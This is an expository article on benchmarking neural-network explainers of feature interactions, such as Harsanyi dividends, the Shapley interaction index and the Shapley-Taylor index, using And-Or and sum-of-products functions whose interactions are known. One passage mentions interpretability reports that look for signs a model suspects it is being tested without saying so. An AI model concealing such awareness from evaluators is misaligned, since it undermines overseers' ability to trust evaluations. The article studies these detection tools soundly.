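# Testing neural-network explainers on And-Or functions with known interactions

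## What an interaction is and how an explainer measures it

A neural network computes its output using many fitted parameters, and nobody can tell from them why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that looks for such reasons after training. Its basic tool is the explainer, a method that takes a model and an input and reports which parts of the input produced the output. Most explainers return one score for each part, such as each word of a sentence or each patch of a photograph. A smaller family returns groups of parts that the model uses together. Researchers test that family on And-Or functions, small formulas made of AND and OR operations, because they can work out the correct groups beforehand.

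Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, show why groups of words matter with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down" and push a network's output towards that meaning. Masking any one of them removes this effect. A method that gives one score per word has to split the effect among the three, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether the words act as a phrase or each matter a little on their own.

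An interaction pattern is a set of input variables, such as {take, it, easy}, whose joint presence changes the output beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. Some papers call it a "causal pattern", "concept" or "primitive". Ren and colleagues use "causal" to describe the mathematical dependence of the network's output on its input, and make no claim about causes in the world that produced the data.

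### A network as a function on subsets

To measure a pattern, an explainer needs the network's output on versions of the input with some variables missing. For a fixed network and input, we number the input's variables 1 to n. Whoever runs the method chooses what counts as a variable. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, chose as variables ten patches of each image, ten words or phrases of each prompt, and nine regions of each 3D point cloud.

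The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, researchers often use the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Unlike p, the log-odds can exceed 1, which makes them more natural to break into a sum of effects.

Let N be the set of all n variables and S any subset of it. Let $x_S$ be the input with the variables in S kept and all others masked, and $v(x_S)$ the network's output on it. For a fixed network and input, v depends only on S, so everything an explainer of this kind can learn is in a table of $2^n$ outputs, one for each subset. Filling the table takes 1,024 runs of the network per image with 10 variables and more than 33 million with 25. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in an analysis that started from 25 blocks per image, so they merged neighbouring blocks until 13 variables remained.

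The symbol $x_S$ hides a decision, though. A network with six input slots cannot run on four. Masking therefore means replacing the absent variable with a fixed reference number, its baseline value:

$$(x_S)_i = x_i \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad (x_S)_i = r_i \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $r_i$ is the baseline value of variable i. Common choices are zero and the variable's average over the data set. For text, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, describe the usual practice of swapping a word for a special mask token or a fixed embedding. Fixed numbers are not the only option. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list two others: average the output over many reference inputs, or average it over the values that the missing variables plausibly take given the ones that remain. These two agree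 only when the variables are statistically independent.

### AND patterns and OR patterns

An AND interaction such as {take, it, easy} affects the output only if every variable in the set is unmasked, while an OR interaction needs only one unmasked variable. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate an OR interaction with the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative, so the negative effect disappears only when both words are masked.

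The standard measure of an AND interaction is the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from game theory, where it measures what a group of players gains by cooperating. For a set S it is

$$w_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'}).$$

The interaction of S is the output with all of S kept, minus the outputs with one member of S masked, plus those with two members masked, and so on with alternating signs until everything is masked. The variables outside S stay masked throughout. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the quantity's mathematical name, the Möbius transform.

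For two variables the formula has four terms:

$$w_{\{1,2\}} = v(x_{\{1,2\}}) - v(x_{\{1\}}) - v(x_{\{2\}}) + v(x_\emptyset).$$

The dividend of a single variable is $w_{\{1\}} = v(x_{\{1\}}) - v(x_\emptyset)$. Both terms are easy to compute by hand for an AND and an OR of two 0/1 variables when both inputs are 1 and the baseline value is 0.

| Variables kept | AND: output | AND: dividend | OR: output | OR: dividend |
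|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The dividends of AND are (0, 0, 1), with nothing for either variable alone and the whole effect on the pair. The dividends of OR are (1, 1, −1). Each variable alone raises the output by 1, but both together also raise it by only 1, so the −1 on the pair removes the double count. The inclusion-exclusion rule generalizes this correction to larger formulas. A negative dividend can mean that two variables are redundant, as in OR, rather than that they work against each other.

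So in terms of dividends, an OR of two variables contains three patterns. Someone who expected one will think the explainer has made a mistake. Li and Zhang give a separate formula that does return one:

$$w^{OR}_S = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(x_{N \setminus L}) \quad \text{for non-empty } S.$$

This formula is the dividend with "kept" and "masked" exchanged and the sign reversed. For the OR function above, it gives 0 for each single variable and 1 for the pair. For the AND function, it gives 1 for each single variable and −1 for the pair. Both formulas describe the same table of outputs, but which list of patterns counts as correct depends on the formula the explainer uses.

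### The dividends reproduce every masked output

Ren and colleagues prove that the dividends, added up, give back the network's output on every one of the $2^n$ masked inputs. For any set T of kept variables,

$$v(x_T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} w_S.$$

For the OR function, the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with both variables kept and 0 + 1 = 1 with only variable 1 kept, matching the table. The general proof is to substitute the definition of the dividend into the right-hand side and count how often each output $v(x_L)$ occurs. When L is smaller than T, the occurrences have alternating signs and cancel, leaving only $v(x_T)$.

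No other assignment of effects to AND patterns has this property. The effect of the empty set must equal the output on the fully masked input. This determines the effect of each single variable, which determines the effects of pairs, and so on for larger sets. If OR patterns are also allowed, the assignment is no longer unique, because the output can be divided between AND and OR patterns in many ways that all match. Li and Zhang look for the division with the smallest total of absolute effects, to get a short list of patterns.

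The theorem holds for any function on subsets, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers, so an exact match on all masked inputs is not evidence that the network uses the patterns in question. Li and Zhang (2023), working within the same research programme, warn in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the dividend might be only a mathematical transformation of the output. They look for properties that the theorem does not guarantee, such as a short list of strong patterns and the same patterns recurring across inputs and networks. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 2,048 possible AND and OR effects per input (1,024 for the point clouds), the networks they examined had on average between 10 and 79 that were not negligible, and the strongest 100 reproduced the masked outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997. The lists are short partly because the fitting procedure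 favours short lists.

### How the baseline value changes the list

The dividends are exact for whatever masked outputs they are computed from, so a bad baseline value distorts them. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. The function $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ has the value w at the input $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$. With baseline values 2 and 3, masking either variable sets its factor to zero, and the dividends show one pattern, {p, q}, with effect w. If the baseline value is 1 for both variables, the four masked outputs become 2w, −2w, −w and w, and the dividends become 2w for the empty set, −4w for {p}, −3w for {q} and 6w for {p, q}. The dividends still add up to w, but there are now four patterns instead of one, and the effect of {p, q} is six times too large.

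They prove that, in general, m wrong baseline values can break a single pattern of this form into as many as $2^m$. They also measured the original effects that survived masking plus the new effects that masking created, as a ratio to the original effects, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, a zero baseline scored 1.17 and the average value scored 0.30. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, zero scored 0.66 and the average scored 0.80. Baseline values learned by optimisation did better on both data sets, scoring 0.22 and 0.12. The optimisation favours simple explanations, which is correct for the example with one true pattern but is an assumption in other cases.

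With real networks, a masked input may also look like nothing in the training data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show an image classifier that detects a brain tumour in a full scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. Any dividend computed from such an output includes the network's reaction to the patches. Many small test functions largely avoid this problem because their variables are 0 or 1 and the baseline value is 0, so masking a variable is the same as setting it to false.

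### Two older measures: SI and STI

Tests usually compare dividends with two other ways to score a group, the Shapley interaction index (SI) and the Shapley-Taylor index (STI). Both extend the Shapley value, which divides a game's winnings among single players by adding the players in random order and averaging how much the winnings change when each one joins.

A dividend measures the joint effect of a set of variables T with all other variables masked. SI treats T as one unit, adds it and the other variables in random order, and averages T's joint effect when the variables added before it are present. STI has a maximum set size k. It equals the dividend for sets smaller than k and is zero for sets larger than k. For sets of size k, it adds the variables individually in random order and averages T's joint effect when the variables that precede all of T's members are present.

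Both turn out to be weighted sums of dividends, as Ren and colleagues prove:

$$SI(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} \frac{1}{|S|+1}\, w_{S \cup T}$$

$$STI_k(T) = \begin{cases} w_T & |T| < k \\ \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} \binom{|S|+k}{k}^{-1} w_{S \cup T} & |T| = k \\ 0 & |T| > k \end{cases}$$

A set thus collects credit from larger patterns that contain it, even when it is no pattern itself. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$ with all three variables at 1. It has three single-variable effects and one three-way pattern, and no pair interacts on its own. The formulas give:

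| Set | Dividend | SI | STI, k = 2 | STI, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each single variable | 1 | 1 + c/3 | 1 | 1 |
| each pair | 0 | c/2 | c/3 | 0 |
| all three | c | c | 0 | c |

With k = 2, STI cannot assign a value to the true three-way pattern, so it spreads the pattern's effect over the three pairs. SI assigns a value to the pattern, but also to the pairs, and once c exceeds 6 it ranks each pair above each single variable. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider SI's pair values inflated, since the pairs together receive 3c/2 from a term worth c. Tsai and colleagues object that STI assigns too much to sets of the maximum size. STI and the dividends coincide when k is at least as large as the biggest pattern in the function.

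The measures differ more sharply on a majority vote among three variables, which outputs 1 when at least two are present. Each pair has a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of −2, which corrects for counting three winning pairs when all three variables are present. SI gives every pair 1 + ½ · (−2) = 0, so a reader who looks only at pairs would conclude that no two variables interact. STI with k = 2 gives each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the −2 that SI assigns to the triple unintuitive, but the triple's dividend is also −2, so the same objection applies to it. SI and STI are sound summaries of how a group behaves on average, but they were not designed to list the separate terms of a formula. Tests that require such a list therefore favour the dividend.

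### A test with a known answer

Such a test begins with a function whose patterns a person can derive without the explainer. Ren and colleagues use $y = x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$ with 0/1 variables. This is an Add-Mul function, a sum of products in which each product acts as an AND. When every variable is 1, the patterns are {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}, each worth 1. The explainer receives the function and the input but not this list. It masks variables, reads the outputs (masking $x_4$, for instance, lowers y from 3 to 1) and returns the sets to which it assigns the largest effects. The tester then compares these sets with the list. This is a fair test of the explainer if it runs on the formula itself, but a network trained on data from the formula may have learned something else.

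## Why nobody can list the interactions a trained network has learned

Researchers who test explainers on small formulas usually justify the choice in a sentence. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, wrote that they "had no ground-truth annotations of inter-word interactions" for the language networks they studied. Ren and colleagues wrote that for most realistic data sets and models "people could not annotate the ground-truth patterns", and cited the 2020 paper in support. Neither paper explains the reasons in much detail. There are several, and a tester should distinguish them because using a small formula removes only some of them.

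### People can label the task, not the network

An annotator can draw a box around the cab in a photograph to record what matters for the task. The developers of CAM, an explainer for image classifiers, scored it by how often its highlighted region matched such a box, counting a match when the overlap was at least half of the combined area. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues object in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that the box depends only on the photograph and its label, so the supposed correct answer is the same for every network. If a network recognises cabs by the road beneath them, an explainer that highlights the road is right about the network but fails the test.

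Mucsányi and colleagues call the underlying mistake confirmation bias. Another explainer traced a translation network's German word "morgen" mostly to the English "morning", and its developers took this as a good sign. A bilingual reader would expect that link, but the network may have relied on something else.

With groups of words, human guesses are worse still. Ren and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and measured how it handled the words "not very smart" at the end of a longer sentence. These are the dividends of every non-empty subset of the three words:

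| Words | Dividend |
|---|---|
| {not, smart} | −13.481 |
| {not, very} | −12.826 |
| {smart} | 6.568 |
| {very, smart} | 3.720 |
| {not} | 0.939 |
| {not, very, smart} | 0.837 |
| {very} | −0.197 |

The whole phrase has one of the weakest dividends in the table, and a slightly positive one, yet most readers would probably mark it if asked which words work together here. The pattern {not, very} has almost the strongest effect, but few readers would mark it separately. The seven numbers add up to −14.44, so the phrase as a whole does push the output towards "negative". An annotator would therefore judge the direction correctly but list the wrong interactions.

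### Two meanings of "ground truth"

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two meanings of ground truth. One is the process that produced the data, in which certain features are responsible for the label. The other is the model's behaviour, for which the correct explanation consists of the features that influence its prediction, even if the model has learned something false or undesirable. When the data come from a formula, these correspond to the generating function, which produced the data, and the fitted function, which the trained model computes.

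The function a network learns can differ from the function that generated its data, even when the network predicts every training example correctly. Suppose the generating function is $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and a third variable $x_3$ happens to equal $x_2$ in every training example. A network that computes $x_1$ AND $x_3$ is then correct on all of them, but its interaction is {1, 3} instead of {1, 2}. An explainer that returns {1, 3} describes the network perfectly but scores zero when tested against the generating function.

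The German research centre DFKI, in its online catalogue of metrics for explanations, uses "plausibility" for agreement with human judgement and "fidelity" for agreement with a rationale that the data-generating process uniquely defines. It also states the assumption behind both comparisons, that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended rationale. In the example with $x_3$, this assumption fails even though the network is 100% accurate. The catalogue mentions restricting the test to inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, but that wouldn't help here because the network makes no mistakes. So an explanation can agree with the generating function without agreeing with the network. Ren and colleagues concede this for the networks they trained on And-Or functions, where nothing ensured that the network had learned the exact rule.

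Two networks trained on the same data can learn quite different interactions. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and compared their dividends on the same input. Their similarity score adds up the smaller of the two absolute dividends over all subsets and divides by the sum of the larger ones, so identical networks score 1. On three data sets (television news, census records and bicycle rentals), ordinary five-layer networks scored between 0.25 and 0.40. If the two networks' absolute dividends have the same total, a score of 0.25 means that they share about 40% of it, and 0.40 about 57%. Pairs of five-layer networks that had also trained on deliberately misleading inputs scored higher, at 0.45 to 0.63.

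These figures are rough because the score ignores signs and includes every tiny effect. Ignoring signs makes the networks look more alike, since an effect of +1 in one and −1 in the other counts as full agreement. Disagreement among the tiny effects makes them look less alike. Even so, a single human-made list of interactions for each input cannot be correct for both networks in such a pair.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that comparing each model's explanation with one ideal answer hides the differences between models that perform about equally well. Someone can even choose one of these models that keeps the same predictions but misleads the explainer, and the comparison will still rate the false explanation highly. This is a strong objection to an answer key that comes from the data or from human opinion. It has less force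 against a key derived separately from each model, which is possible only when the tester can read the model.

### The circularity argument

In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues also give a more general reason why no answer key exists, which they call a chicken-and-egg problem. People build explainers because they lack a correct explanation of the model. If they had one, they would already have a good explanation and would not need to study what makes one good.

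The argument is sound for any single case in which somebody needs an explainer, because they need it only when they don't have the answer, and without the answer they can't check the explainer. But people can still test the explainer on other cases where they know the answer, even though they don't need it for those cases. Laboratories do this with a new blood test, checking it on samples whose contents they know before using it on unknown samples.

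The textbook describes tests that avoid this problem. In one, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and watch whether the explanation changes. An explainer named Guided Backpropagation produced much the same outlines throughout, so its output can have depended very little on the network. Another test uses photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a class name written in the corner. A good explainer should highlight the names if they are always right, because the network will almost certainly use such an easy cue, but not if they are mostly wrong. The known answer is still an assumption about what the network learned, although a fairly safe one.

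*Would this change your answer?* (2026) argues for such tests in a different setting, the explanation of unusual behaviour in language models. Anyone with access to the model could answer its test questions by changing the prompt and running it again, so doing well on them is of no direct use. But the paper argues that people need interpretability tools most where no other method can check the answer. One example is the reports Anthropic published with its models Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, which use such tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody knows the true answer in those cases, and the reports' conclusions are hedged for that reason. The paper argues that the best available substitute is a test with known answers whose questions have the same form as the real ones. This is a good reply to the circularity argument, but it depends on how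 closely the test questions resemble the real ones. A formula with eight inputs and a language model with billions of weights both have interactions, but whether an explainer that handles the first will also handle the second has to be tested separately.

Testing an explainer of interactions can be circular. Given a definition of interaction, such as the Harsanyi dividend, a correct list of a network's interactions exists, and a computer can produce it for a small input by running the network on every subset of the input variables. But if the explainer being tested computes Harsanyi dividends, that list is its own output, so comparing the two would not show whether the explainer is correct.

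Zhang, Xie and colleagues' explainer estimates a measure of interaction by sampling, because computing it exactly takes too much computation. To check the estimates on five kinds of language network, they calculated the exact value by brute force, which was feasible only for sentences of fewer than 12 words, and found that the two were close. This is a proper test of the sampling, but it is not evidence that the measure captures what the network does with the words, since both numbers come from the same definition. They also reported that the word groups they found in BERT, a widely used language network, usually matched whole phrases and broke at conjunctions and punctuation. This shows agreement with human grammar, or plausibility in DFKI's sense.

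The solution is to use an answer that doesn't come from the explainer's formula. Mucsányi and colleagues remark in passing that a model is always faithful to itself, but they dismiss this as useless because nobody understands the model. A short formula is an exception because it is both the model and a readable explanation of it.

### The number of candidate patterns

Any subset of the variables might be a pattern, so n variables give $2^n$ candidates, counting the empty set. The table shows how this number grows, how long it would take to produce all the masked outputs at a million runs per second (a generous rate for most networks), and how long a person would need to consider every set for ten seconds.

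| Variables | Candidate sets | Computer time | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds | just under 3 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 second | about 2,900 hours |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁶ years | about 4 × 10²³ years |

With 100 input variables, there are too many sets of variables for a person or a machine to list. With 20, a machine can list them all but a person can't. With 10, an annotator could work through the whole list in a morning, but couldn't tell from looking at the network and the input whether a given set has an effect. So the exponential number of sets, the obstacle people mention most readily, matters least for inputs of the size on which researchers normally compute dividends.

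For larger inputs, researchers shrink the problem, and each way of doing so assumes something about the answer. Ren and colleagues cut handwritten digits by hand into eight connected parts and treated each part as one variable, which leaves 256 sets of parts. The dividend of a group of parts is then the sum of the dividends of all pixel sets that include pixels from every part in the group and from no other part. An interaction between two pixels inside the same part therefore shows up as an effect of that part alone. The resulting list is exact for the chosen parts, but cutting the digits differently gives a different list.

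Zhang, Xie and colleagues considered only runs of neighbouring words, citing earlier evidence that words further apart interact much less. In a 20-word sentence, this leaves 210 runs out of more than a million possible sets of words. But {not, smart}, which had the strongest effect in the example above, isn't a run because "very" stands between the two words. The shortcut may be right on average and still miss the most important pattern in a particular sentence.

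Networks seem to have only a few dozen strong patterns per input, but that doesn't identify which sets of variables form them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 variables from 100, and computing the dividend of one such set takes 1,024 runs of the network.

### The correct list changes with the baseline value and the output

Even if there are few enough sets for someone to check them all, the question of which patterns the network uses on a given input has no single answer, because the dividends depend on two choices that the network doesn't determine.

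The interactions found in a network depend on the baseline values used to mask its variables. A wrong baseline can split one pattern into many, but it can also hide patterns. If a variable's value equals its baseline value, masking it changes nothing, so every set that contains it has a dividend of zero. Suppose a network predicts income from census records, and the baseline value for age is the average, say 38. For a person aged 38, age cannot appear in any pattern, however much the network relies on it, though it could if the baseline were zero. Whether an annotator is right that "age and education interact for this person" therefore depends on a baseline that the annotator may never have seen.

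There is also no error signal that identifies the right baseline, because each baseline gives its own list of interactions and each list fits its own masked inputs perfectly. Ren and colleagues optimise the baseline to shorten the list, but say that how to define the best baseline remains an open problem. Mucsányi and colleagues go further and say that there is no "correct" way to encode a missing input. For example, masking part of an image with the usual grey patch is risky if the network's task is to detect grey boxes.

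The same mask can also affect two networks differently. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers covered parts of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, an image classifier of an older design, switched to labels such as "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern the patches made. A classifier with the newer transformer design kept its answer or gave another reasonable one. A baseline that represents absence fairly well for one network may add information for another, so testers can't choose a baseline for a data set without considering the network.

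The other choice is which number to explain. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. In log-odds the two variables simply add. To turn log-odds L into a probability, the classifier applies $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$, and the dividends look quite different:

| Variables kept | Log-odds | Dividend | Probability | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
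| {1} | −1 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.251 |
| {2} | −1 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.251 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.361 |

An explanation of the log-odds finds two separate variables and no interaction, but an explanation of the probability finds that the pair is the strongest pattern. This happens because the conversion from log-odds to probability is S-shaped. Near a probability of zero, adding 3 to the log-odds raises the probability a little, and adding another 3 raises it much more. If the constant is 0 instead of −4, the probability starts at 0.5 and the pair's dividend becomes −0.408, which looks like redundancy, although the log-odds still show no interaction.

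Both descriptions are correct, and researchers choose differently. Ren and colleagues note that people can apply different settings, and they mostly explain the log-odds of the true class. Zhang, Xie and colleagues explain the true class's raw score, which the network computes before converting all the class scores into probabilities. With more than two classes, even these two quantities differ. The log-odds of a class equal its raw score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' scores. A word that only lowers a rival class's score therefore raises the true class's log-odds without changing its raw score.

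Readers can't always tell which output an author used. In the appendix that contains the "not very smart" figures, Ren and colleagues state that the output is the probability of positive sentiment. But the dividend of a pair is the sum of two outputs minus the sum of two others, so for probabilities it must lie between −2 and 2, which rules out the reported −13.481. The figures must come from some other output, perhaps the log-odds. Anyone reproducing the list from the stated setting would get different numbers and possibly a different ranking.

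The tester can remove this obstacle by stating the variables, baseline and output, because a list of patterns is correct or incorrect only relative to those choices. A formula on 0/1 variables has a natural choice for each, but the tester still has to give the explainer the same ones.

### Many internal mechanisms, one list of dividends

Research in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm that a network's neurons carry out, raises a more radical doubt. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's methods lead to a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. When they ran each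 circuit alone, 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

For each of these circuits, the researchers then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gate's value matched the neuron's activity throughout the data. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with just two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could act as each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers altered those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

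When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in the experiment had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but they say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why.

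A network that computes XOR can have tens of thousands of equally good internal explanations, but its dividends depend only on its outputs for the masked inputs. For XOR with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, there are four of these outputs: 0 with nothing kept, 1 with either variable kept alone, and 0 with both kept. The dividends are therefore 1 for {1}, 1 for {2} and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the pair. All 85 circuits give the same four outputs, at least after rounding to 0 or 1, so they all have the same dividends. Ren and colleagues proved that only one list of AND patterns is possible once the variables, baseline and output are fixed.

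The network's outputs uniquely determine the dividends, so dividends cannot distinguish between networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. For example, XOR can be computed as "$x_1$ OR $x_2$, but not both", which uses the AND of the two inputs as an intermediate step, or as "$x_1$ without $x_2$, or $x_2$ without $x_1$", which never forms that AND. The pair has a dividend of −2 either way. A dividend on a set of variables is therefore no evidence that some neuron detects that set. It describes how the output responds to masking, so an explainer that finds it has explained the network's behaviour on those inputs but not its neurons.

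This is good enough for a test, because scoring needs one answer key, and anybody can work one out on paper from the outputs of XOR, whose rule is known and whose table has four rows. A trained network with ten variables has a table of 1,024 rows for every input, and nobody knows the values in those rows until they run the network.

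## Writing a function whose interactions are known

The easiest test function to write is a sum of products of 0/1 variables, such as this example from Ren and colleagues:

$$v(x) = x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6.$$

Each product acts as an AND, so when every input is 1 and the baseline value is 0, the patterns are {1}, {2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}, each with an effect of 1. A reader can identify these patterns from the formula without computing a dividend.

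### Why the terms of a sum are its patterns

Two facts about the dividend make the copied list correct. The dividend only adds and subtracts outputs, so the dividends of a sum of functions are the sums of their dividends, and we can treat each term separately. The other fact is that a single product has exactly one non-zero dividend. Take the term $c\,x_2x_3$:

- A set that lacks variable 2 or variable 3 has a dividend of 0, because the term is 0 on every masked input that enters the calculation.
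- The set {2, 3} has a dividend of c, because the term is c when both variables are kept and 0 otherwise.
- A larger set, such as {2, 3, 4}, has a dividend of 0. The term is c with {2, 3, 4} kept and also c with {2, 3} kept, and these two outputs enter with opposite signs. With more extra variables there are more such outputs, half of them positive and half negative.

Ren and colleagues prove both facts in general and call them the linearity and interaction distribution axioms.

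The list depends on the input as well as the formula. If $x_3$ is 0 and the other five variables are 1, only {1} and {4, 6} remain, because variable 3 is at its baseline value and cannot be part of any pattern. A tester therefore needs a rule that produces a list for each input. For sums of products, a term counts when all its variables are 1.

This rule makes long terms rare in the answer key. If each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a term with k variables is active on one input in $2^k$. In 200 random inputs, a five-variable term is active about six times, and a ten-variable term is probably never active.

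### Published sets built from sums

Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions of this kind, each with 10 variables and between 10 and 100 terms, and drew 200 random binary inputs for each function. With at least 10 different terms in 10 variables, some terms must share variables unless every term is a single variable. Sharing is harmless in a sum because each term keeps its own dividend. Anyone who generates terms at random should remove duplicates, though, because $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2$ has a single pattern with an effect of 2.

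Because every term in this set has a coefficient of 1, the key records which sets interact but gives no information about how strongly. Ren and colleagues therefore built a second set of the same size with a different coefficient on each term. One function in that set is

$$3x_1 - 2x_2x_3 - x_3x_4x_5 + 5x_4x_6.$$

With all inputs at 1, the dividends are the coefficients 3, −2, −1 and 5, and every other set of inputs has a dividend of 0. If $x_3$ is 0, only the dividends 3 and 5 remain. A tester can also use these known values to check the size and sign of each effect.

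The idea comes from Zhang, Xie and colleagues, who built three larger sets of 10,000 functions each. Their published examples, all on 0/1 variables, are:

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Addition-Multiplication | $x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_4x_5 + x_6 + x_7$ |
| AND-OR | $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) OR ($x_4$ AND $x_5$) OR $x_6$ OR $x_7$ |
| Exponential | $x_1^{x_2} + x_3^{x_4} + x_5 + x_6$ |

The answer key in these sets lists correct groupings of variables rather than patterns. The tester picks a run of neighbouring variables, such as {2, 3, 4, 5}, for the explainer to divide into groups. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' explainer treats each group as one player and looks for the division with the largest total Shapley value. Grouping variables joined by multiplication or AND raises the total, grouping variables joined by OR lowers it, and grouping variables joined by addition leaves it unchanged. For the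 first example, both {2, 3}, {4, 5} and the undivided {2, 3, 4, 5} are therefore correct. For the AND-OR example, only {2, 3}, {4, 5} is correct.

A division puts every variable in exactly one group, so it cannot describe a function with the terms $x_2x_3$ and $x_3x_4x_5$, which share a variable. It also leaves out effects inside a group. In the exponential set, $x_1^{x_2}$ is 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and 1 otherwise, with the usual convention that $0^0 = 1$. On 0/1 variables, it equals $1 - x_2 + x_1x_2$. The key correctly groups variables 1 and 2, but a test of dividends would also need the effect of −1 on {2}.

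In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built another family of functions to test an explainer that arranges words in a tree. It has 2,048 functions of 11 binary variables. Half of them apply AND first and then OR, and the other half do the reverse. There are 1,024 ways to cut a row of 11 variables into consecutive groups, so each half probably contains every grouping once. The correct answer for each function is its tree of groups. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that even a good explainer cannot get a perfect score, because the explainer joins two branches at a time, while a node in the true tree may have many.

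### Terms that are only approximately AND

The tests in Ren and colleagues' paper also include 100 functions that use a sigmoid, written $\sigma$, which is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. These have 6 to 12 binary variables, and again there are 200 random inputs per function. The recipe comes from Ren, Zhou and colleagues, who needed functions with known baseline values. One example is

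$$v(x) = -x_1x_2x_3 - \sigma(5x_4x_5 - 5x_6 - 2.5).$$

The sigmoid is above 0.5 only when $x_4 = x_5 = 1$ and $x_6 = 0$. Ren and colleagues count the term as active in that case and call {4, 5, 6} a pattern. If $x_6$ is 1, the key contains only {1, 2, 3}.

This key is correct only with a particular baseline. Variable 6 contributes by being 0, so with a baseline of 0, masking it changes nothing and it cannot appear in any pattern. Ren, Zhou and colleagues give such variables a baseline value of 1. The dividends of the sigmoid term for the input $x_4 = x_5 = 1$, $x_6 = 0$ are below. Their signs are reversed in the full function, which subtracts the term.

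| Set | Baseline of $x_6$ is 1 | Baseline of $x_6$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| {6} | 0.075 | 0 |
| {4, 5} | 0.075 | 0.848 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 0.773 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0 for every variable, a correct explainer returns {4, 5}, and the tester marks it wrong because the declared pattern is {4, 5, 6}. With the right baseline, {4, 5, 6} is by far the strongest pattern, but {6} and {4, 5} also have small effects because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.

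The leftovers are larger in other functions of this family. One function by Ren, Zhou and colleagues is the sum of a sigmoid of variables 1 to 3, the product $x_4x_5$ with a minus sign, and a quarter of the square of $x_6 + x_7$. They list one pattern per term, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}. For 0/1 variables, the last term equals $0.25x_6 + 0.25x_7 + 0.5x_6x_7$. The two single variables together have as much effect as the pair, but the list includes only the pair. So the list shows which variables work together but omits some non-zero dividends.

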